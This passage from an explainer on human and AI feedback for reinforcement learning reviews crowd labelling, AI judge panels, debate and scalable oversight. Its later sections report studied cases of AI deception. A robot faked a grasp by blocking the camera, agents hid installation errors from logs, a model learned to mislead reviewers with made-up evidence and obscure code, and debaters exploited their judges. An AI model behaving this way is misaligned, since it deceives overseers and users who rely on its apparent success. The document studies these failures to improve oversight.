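The method stops when the guesses no longer change. If Ana picks clip A while Ben and Cleo pick clip B, the method gives A, although a majority vote would give B. Ana's vote multiplies the odds of A by 9 (0.9/0.1), and the other two votes each divide them by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4), which leaves odds of 4 to 1 for A, or 80%. The full version also estimates which mistakes each person makes. For example, someone might often call bad landings good but rarely call good landings bad.

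These estimates are unreliable for weak labellers unless they have judged many of the same pairs. With 100 shared pairs, chance alone typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points, which would hide the difference between 58% and 52%. Including some questions with known answers is often simpler. The method also assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed. If Ben copies Cleo, the method will count their agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

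Another difficulty is that a question about preferences may have no single right answer. If most passengers like fast landings and a few like gentle ones, the method will score the minority as unreliable and reduce their influence.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines estimates of trainers' reliability with a method for choosing which questions to ask them. After each attempt, the program selects the actions whose quality is most uncertain, and trainers judge whether those actions were right. The program estimates each trainer's reliability from the answers as they come in.

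They tested the method with four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. In one task, the agent gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows how much of the time patients' blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
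| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback. Choosing uncertain actions added 5 to 8 percentage points, but made almost no difference in a simulated taxi game, perhaps because many routes work equally well there.

A separate test in a small Pac-Man game supports estimating a trainer's reliability rather than assuming it. The agent learned poorly when the program was wrongly set to treat a trainer as right 80% of the time, but it learned well from trainers of every quality when the program estimated their accuracy. The simulated trainers made random errors, though, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle people who share a misunderstanding.

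### Can a crowd replace a carefully written reward?

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare clips from 30 tasks. To test their quality checks, they had experts label clips of a car turning left, then had five workers label clips under three conditions. Workers agreed with the experts least when they had only a task description. Agreement was higher when they saw five examples with an expert's analysis, and discarding labels from workers who did badly on questions with known answers raised it to 98%.

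The 98% covers only the labels that passed the filter, so it overstates how well an average worker did. The project also paid for the labels it threw away. Still, the five examples improved accuracy before any filtering, and an expert has to write them only once.

Yuan and colleagues then trained some agents on the crowd's labels, some on error-free labels that a program generated from each task's hand-designed reward, and some directly on that reward. The table shows average results for several groups of tasks and two Atari games. In the first three rows, a score of 100 means expert performance.

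| Task | Hand-designed reward | Program's labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| *Breakout* (game score) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| *Q\*bert* (game score) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The crowd did slightly worse than the program on the robot and maze tasks but better at driving. It also did better in all five Atari games tested, although the difference was tiny in three of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that untrained people could beat the program's error-free labels because the program counts only the reward within a clip, while people also consider where the behaviour is heading. Participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game also looked ahead in this way.

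With only three training runs per result, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experiments also don't compare agents trained on crowd labels with agents trained on expert labels.

### Using labels only to decide where to explore

Checking and weighting labels reduces errors but doesn't remove them, and in ordinary RLHF the remaining errors shape the reward that the agent tries to maximise. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, limit the damage by using people's answers for a different purpose. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), applies to tasks with a goal that a picture can show, such as a kitchen with the microwave open. It repeats these steps:

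1. The robot tries to reach the goal, and the program stores every situation it gets into.
2. People see pictures of two stored situations and say which is closer to the goal.
3. A model learns from their answers, through the Bradley–Terry formula, to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
4. The program picks a stored situation that seems close. The robot returns to it and tries random actions from there.
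5. The program trains the policy on what the robot actually did. If the robot was trying to open the microwave but opened a cabinet, the attempt becomes an example of how to open the cabinet.

People's answers affect step 4 but not step 5, so a wrong answer can send the robot to explore in the wrong place but can't teach it that the wrong place is the goal. The program also never relies completely on the estimated distances. It picks each stored situation s with this probability:

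P(s) = exp(−α·f(s)) / Σ exp(−α·f(s′)), where the sum runs over every stored situation s′

Here f is the estimated distance to the goal, and α controls how strongly the estimates affect the program's choices. Suppose two situations have estimated distances of 1 and 3. At α = 1, the program picks the one that seems nearer 88% of the time. If people's mistakes have put the two in the wrong order, it still picks the better one 12% of the time, so exploration slows down but doesn't stop. At α = 0, people's feedback has no effect, and the program picks each half the time.

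In simulations, Torne and colleagues found that adding a lot of noise to the answers slowed learning, but the agent still learned the task. When they asked less often, the agent needed fewer labels but more practice. They therefore recommend asking often when training a real robot, whose time is scarce, and infrequently in simulation.

### A hundred and nine volunteers in a simulated kitchen

To test HuGE with a crowd, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries on three continents. The simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Volunteers could answer on a phone at any time and press a button if they didn't know. The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average.

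The volunteers gave 2,678 labels in about three hours of total work. The robot learned the task better from these labels than from labels generated by a simple distance formula or from 1,670 labels given by four people. The researchers suggest that more varied feedback does no harm, which is fair, but the larger group also gave 60% more labels, so the experiment can't show that variety helped.

The volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the research team and its collaborators, and nearly three-quarters had a college or graduate degree. They may have tried harder than paid strangers would.

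HuGE also worked on a real robot arm with one labeller per task. The arm learned to pick up and place socks from about 130 labels over at least 20 hours of practice, and to draw the letter U from 150 labels over six hours. In both cases the arm started from five imperfect demonstrations. Because people can answer whenever they like, nobody has to watch the robot throughout these long practice times.

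### Experts and non-experts on the same task

A robot using HuGE has to start each attempt from the same place, so someone or something has to put the socks back. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduced GEAR, a follow-up method that removes most of this work. The robot practises reaching the goal and then returning to the start. Along the way, it heads only for situations it can probably reach from where it is.

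GEAR trained two real robots with labels from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room using 453 labels from 40 workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table using 200 labels from 22 workers in one hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. Someone also had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about every half hour.

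Balsells and colleagues compared experts with non-experts in a simulation where an agent had to find its way through four rooms:

| Labellers | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert crowd | 66 | 445 |
| Expert crowd, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| Single non-expert | 1 | 327 |
| Single expert who knew the algorithm | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from all four sets, and the researchers conclude that using non-experts did not make it perform worse. However, they had screened the non-experts by requiring a qualification for reliable workers and rejecting 12 of 78 people for failing control questions or leaving the task incomplete. The question was also easy. Anyone who understands the map can see which of two positions is closer to a target, so expertise in robotics adds little.

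HuGE and GEAR don't suit every task. They need a goal that the robot can reach, so they can't teach tasks where the manner matters as much as the result, such as driving considerately or landing a spacecraft comfortably. People must also be able to see progress in a picture. Their random exploration is dangerous around people or fragile objects, and it works badly when mistakes are permanent. In the drawing task, one stray line spoiled the attempt, so the researchers had to limit exploration and expand it slowly. GEAR's way of judging which situations the robot can reach works only when things mostly stay still while the robot isn't acting, so it wouldn't work for a falling lander.

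### What a label costs

Balsells and colleagues paid each worker $0.50 for 12 questions that took about two minutes, or about $15 an hour. Four of the 12 were control questions with known answers. The 66 workers they accepted therefore cost $33 for 445 usable labels, or about 7 cents per label.

Gienapp and colleagues reported a similar price in 2025, about 8 cents for each comparison of search answers. Judgements that take longer cost more. At $15 an hour, a ten-second comparison costs 4 cents and a five-minute check of a long answer costs $1.25.

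Whether an expert is worth a higher wage depends on how accurate the non-experts are and what the labels are for. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and is right 90% of the time, while a non-expert charges $15 an hour and takes just as long per answer. Each of the expert's answers then costs 6.7 times as much.

| Non-expert's accuracy | Answers with as much information as one from the expert | Votes on one pair needed to match the expert's accuracy |
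|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 18 | about 40 |

For any purpose, non-experts are cheaper than the expert if they are 80% accurate and more expensive if they are 60% accurate. At 70% accuracy, non-experts provide more information per dollar if each of them judges different pairs, but the expert is the cheaper way to get one answer that is 90% likely to be right. These figures are all based on the assumption that mistakes are independent, so the expert would be more valuable if some pairs misled many non-experts in the same way.

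A small change in non-experts' accuracy can therefore matter more than a large difference in wages. An expert's first few hours may be best spent preparing examples like those that Yuan and colleagues gave their workers.

### Why nine AI judges can be worth about two

A language model can also compare two answers, and a designer can ask several models and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much the extra judges add. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

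The nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94% with the same individual error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

To express the overlap in their mistakes as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

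Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The pattern held for two other sets of sentences and for 1,000 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single model 95.5%. Giving more weight to accurate models barely helped, and the Dawid–Skene method made the results slightly worse on the main task. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

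Buying judgements from different companies' models didn't prevent similar mistakes either. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar mistakes, the two models came from different companies. So a designer who pays for nine judgements may do no better than with the best single judge, although finding that judge requires some items with known answers.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

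### Sending only the hard cases to people

If an AI model labels most pairs correctly, people can concentrate on the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the pairs that the AI probably got wrong. A language model first labels every pair, and the program trains a reward model on those labels. The program then compares each label with the reward model's scores. If the AI preferred answer A and the reward model also scores A much higher, the label is probably right. If the reward model scores both answers about the same or slightly favours B, a person labels the pair. If it strongly favours B, the program reverses the label. The program then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

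Xu and colleagues combined AI labels with 6–7% of the human labels and matched the quality of full human labelling on two public datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Suppose a project has 10,000 pairs and a human label costs 50 cents. Labelling everything by hand would cost $5,000, and labelling 7% would cost $350. The combined method would be cheaper if each AI label cost less than about 46 cents.

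The saving shows that people don't need to label everything, but a designer with a fixed budget also needs to know how much it helps to select which pairs people correct. A fair test would compare the selected pairs with the same number of randomly chosen pairs, also corrected by people.

The method also finds only labels that don't fit the AI's general pattern. If the AI consistently labels longer answers as better, the reward model will learn to score them higher. Its scores will then match the AI's wrong labels, so people may never see them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the labels that look safest, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which for 50,000 pairs means fewer than 50 checks. If 5% of the safest-looking labels were wrong, the sample would contain only two or three wrong labels.

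Designers can similarly route cases between cheap and expensive AI judges. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a fast reward model for most answers and a slower, more expensive language model when the reward model is uncertain. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) proposes choosing judges by the type of case, since a judge may be worth its price on safety questions or deliberately misleading answers but not elsewhere. Neither approach involves a person, so a mistake that all the models share would go uncorrected.

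People remain harder to replace in testing models than in training them. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge can at most halve the number of known correct answers needed to evaluate a model at least as capable as the judge, even with the best correction for the judge's errors.

### What an AI judge inherits from people

An AI judge still depends on human work. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, Liu and colleagues gave their AI labellers their human annotators' written guidelines, without the instructions about using AI tools. They also gave them up to eight examples that people had already checked. Xu and colleagues gave their AI labeller a description of the task, the user's own principles and some examples.

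The AI's labels therefore reflect any gaps in the guidelines and any habits of the people who labelled the examples. If those people tended to mistake confidence for accuracy, the AI could learn the habit from eight of their labels and repeat it in a million of its own. The AI can also pick up such habits from any human feedback its developers used to train it, which the designer of a new project usually can't inspect.

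AI judges also have faults. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* cites research showing that the length and order of answers influence automatic judges. In Kohli's test on chatbot answers, all nine models tended to favour the first answer, even though the instructions warned against it. A designer can correct for this by asking again with the order reversed, but that doubles the cost.

Errors that an AI inherits from its annotators are harder to detect, because its labels will match theirs. To find these errors, a designer needs labels from other people who neither wrote the guidelines nor supplied the examples.

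## What can non-experts not judge, whatever form the question takes?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object, using people's comparisons of video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

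More labels would not have solved the problem, because averaging cancels out only independent mistakes and these labellers all saw the same misleading view. Star ratings, rankings and written reasons would have had the same fault, because people would have based them on that view too.

Training also makes shared mistakes more common. Suppose one early clip in a thousand shows the hand in front of the object, and people wrongly prefer it. Almost all the labels are still correct, but the reward model learns to score that position highly, and the agent then trains until it puts the hand there in most of its attempts.

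### When hiding a failure pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when labellers see only part of what an agent does. They assume that a labeller considers everything that might have happened and judges an attempt by its average reward across those possibilities:

Apparent reward = Σ P(events | what the labeller sees) · r(events), where the sum runs over everything that might have happened

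The labeller then chooses between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent rewards in place of true ones. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest apparent reward.

In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can skip a package called CUDA or try to install it, and it can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user, skipping the package 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A trusting user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and a suspicious user puts it at 90%.

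| What the agent does | True average reward | Apparent reward, trusting user | Apparent reward, suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Tries and shows errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | −1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |

The best choice is to skip the package, which avoids the risk of failure. But the trusting user's feedback trains the agent to try installing it and hide any errors, which is the worst choice. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The suspicious user's feedback trains the agent to try installing it openly, because an empty log looks so bad to that user. They call this overjustification, since the agent accepts a worse result to avoid making a bad impression. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the labeller, RLHF can prefer a worse behaviour to the best one only when the worse behaviour involves at least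 one of these two faults.

A learner that knows what labellers believe can partly correct for this. In four simulated tests, such a learner found the best behaviour three times (once by luck, according to the researchers), while ordinary RLHF never did. But designers don't have an exact model of what real people believe. Even with one, the learner could not work out from any number of comparisons how much the user objects to the command that hides errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used that command.

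### Answers and programs that only look right

People may also miss a visible mistake because they lack the time or skill to find it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this more likely. Thirty-five experienced readers saw a language model's answer to a question about a long text, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the researchers used 250 questions and compared the model's work before and after training.

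They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The students had checked programs in a similar way, usually with two or three simple tests.

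The table shows how often people approved wrong work, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work overall after it was trained, although it was barely more often correct. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of participants made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

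When the trained reading model gave a wrong answer, its arguments contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the students' tests. One such program passed all the tests a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reading model saw only the beginning of each text during training. In 86–88% of cases, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

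Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full texts and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts short again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The original researchers told them that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information.

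The human results still show that careful people can approve most of the wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right. But the size of the increase is probably a poor guide to systems whose training rewards them for using the facts. The original study also supports this, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

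### Does an AI's critique help people find mistakes?

A second AI model can list the faults in an answer, so the labeller only has to check whether each fault is real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to a persuasive explanation.

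*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critiques of critiques are even easier to judge. Its 32 annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, answered school mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. The table shows the annotators' results with help from the larger of two AI models.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question | Confidence (1–5) |
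|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8% | 23.2 | 2.2 |
| Two AI solutions | 68.8% | 25.4 | 3.4 |
| Solutions and two critiques | 70.3% | 21.3 | 3.6 |
| Another layer of critiques | 65.6% | 22.9 | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's solutions, which were right 63% of the time, so annotators could have gained almost as much by copying one. The first layer of critiques saved about four minutes but raised accuracy by only one question in 64. With the next layer, annotators were less accurate than with solutions alone but remained slightly more confident.

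*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, shows the danger of deferring to an AI explanation. In it, 162 members of the public checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI explanation. The instructions said that a different AI would check each fact, but the researchers had prompted this AI to justify the facts, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones.

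The study's averages for accuracy and acceptance imply the following rates:

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 4.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people given explanations also accepted more of the correct facts. But they missed most of the errors and were as confident in their judgements as the other group. If five of them voted independently on a wrong fact, the majority would accept it about 68% of the time, so adding people would make the result worse.

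At these rates, judgements provide about 0.40 bits of information per minute with the full article, 0.51 with three paragraphs and 0.43 with an explanation. Explanations therefore save a lot of time but don't give the learner much more information per minute. Selected paragraphs also save time and leave people to reach their own conclusion, but they may omit something important. For facts that summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the whole text, although their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance.

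Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found the same pattern when people checked AI answers for factual errors. Showing people an AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

### Two advisers who disagree

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false answer will be hard to defend against an opponent with an incentive to expose it, so the person only has to judge the points in dispute. They often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

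*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with a single AI adviser, using 448 sessions of each. Half of the 68 participants were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. They all judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning the AI models. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

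The single adviser also gave some people unjustified confidence. Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0 points on a 100-point scale with one adviser and by 9.9 with two.

Each debate session took about 11 minutes. A judgement made with debate was 70.1% accurate and provides 0.12 bits of information, compared with 0.05 bits for an unaided judgement, which was 63.2% accurate. If an unaided judgement takes less than about five minutes, having people judge more claims without debate is more efficient. This assumes their mistakes are random. When many people share a false belief, debate might correct it, but more unaided judgements would only repeat it.

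The most recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 507 non-experts in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In each experiment, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, each AI model wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

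Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The rise after debate is less impressive than it looks because the group started below chance, and guessing again would have brought it to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged a debate, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after a single adviser could also be due to chance.

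After a debate, though, people's more confident judgements were more often correct. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Weighting votes by confidence gave small groups an accuracy of 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

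Earlier studies of debate had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the AI models could read a text that the judge could not see, but without this advantage it did not consistently beat answering directly. They also cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. One reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, but in the other the debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI model that judged them. Debaters could similarly learn to exploit a human judge's consistent weaknesses.

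### Checking one part at a time

A person who can't follow a whole program may be able to check a ten-line piece of it. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite faulty programs as short functions, each with a description of what it should do. The rewritten programs behaved the same as the originals, so they still had the faults. If a function's description is clear, a programmer can compare it with the code and see where the two differ.

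Nineteen non-experts and 11 experts repaired programs for 30 problems. The non-experts could program but rarely solved hard competition problems. With the new layout, the share of programs they repaired completely rose from 30.0% to 63.3%, slightly above the experts' 56.7% without help. The time they needed to reach the same quality fell from 40 minutes to 12. The layout helped little on easy problems.

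The way the language model divided a program affected how easy it was to repair, but people who guessed which of two versions would be easier were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers therefore gave the model examples of versions that had helped programmers. A designer should measure whether a layout helps instead of assuming it does because it looks clearer.

DxHF uses the same idea when it splits long answers into claims, but the idea doesn't work for every task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 members of the public and tested subtasks on the questions where an AI model was least confident. The AI divided each question into about nine parts, answered them, asked people about the parts it was unsure of, and then combined the answers.

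Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on tasks that involved detecting deception. These figures are rough because each comes from a small part of a 122-question test. The AI asked people about only 0.5% of the parts of the long-text questions, so people probably contributed little to the 25-point gain.

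The failure on deception shows that the method requires the person or program dividing up a task to know what might be wrong with it. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the program produced subtasks about gardening, so people could answer every one correctly without considering whether the AI was deceptive.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The help mostly led people to adopt the AI's correct answers rather than to catch its mistakes.

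### When a test can replace the judge

Many tasks have results that can be checked directly, so nobody needs to judge whether an answer looks right. Developers can run a program against tests, a robot can try to lift the object it seems to have grasped, and a user can find out whether CUDA works by opening a program that needs it. Non-experts can often check such results without understanding how the machine produced them.

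A test still covers only what its designer thought to include. The programs that misled the students in the 2024 experiment had learned to pass simple tests, and they also passed the students' own tests. Some outcomes appear too late to be useful, as when nobody exploits a security flaw for a year. The only test of a passenger's comfort or a letter's tone is how people react.

Non-experts are therefore most useful as judges of their own experience and of results they can observe directly. They can also notice things that an AI misses. In Xu and colleagues' study, majority votes among people did about as well as the AI at spotting conversations in which a chatbot had a hidden agenda (83.3% against 81.7%), but people tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI detected technical threats.

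For everything else, a designer needs some judgements from people who can see more. Lang and colleagues mention that a designer could combine many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. If 5% of an agent's attempts only look successful, a full check of 59 random attempts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The designer should sample attempts made after training, because a trick that was rare in the early clips may have become the agent's usual method.
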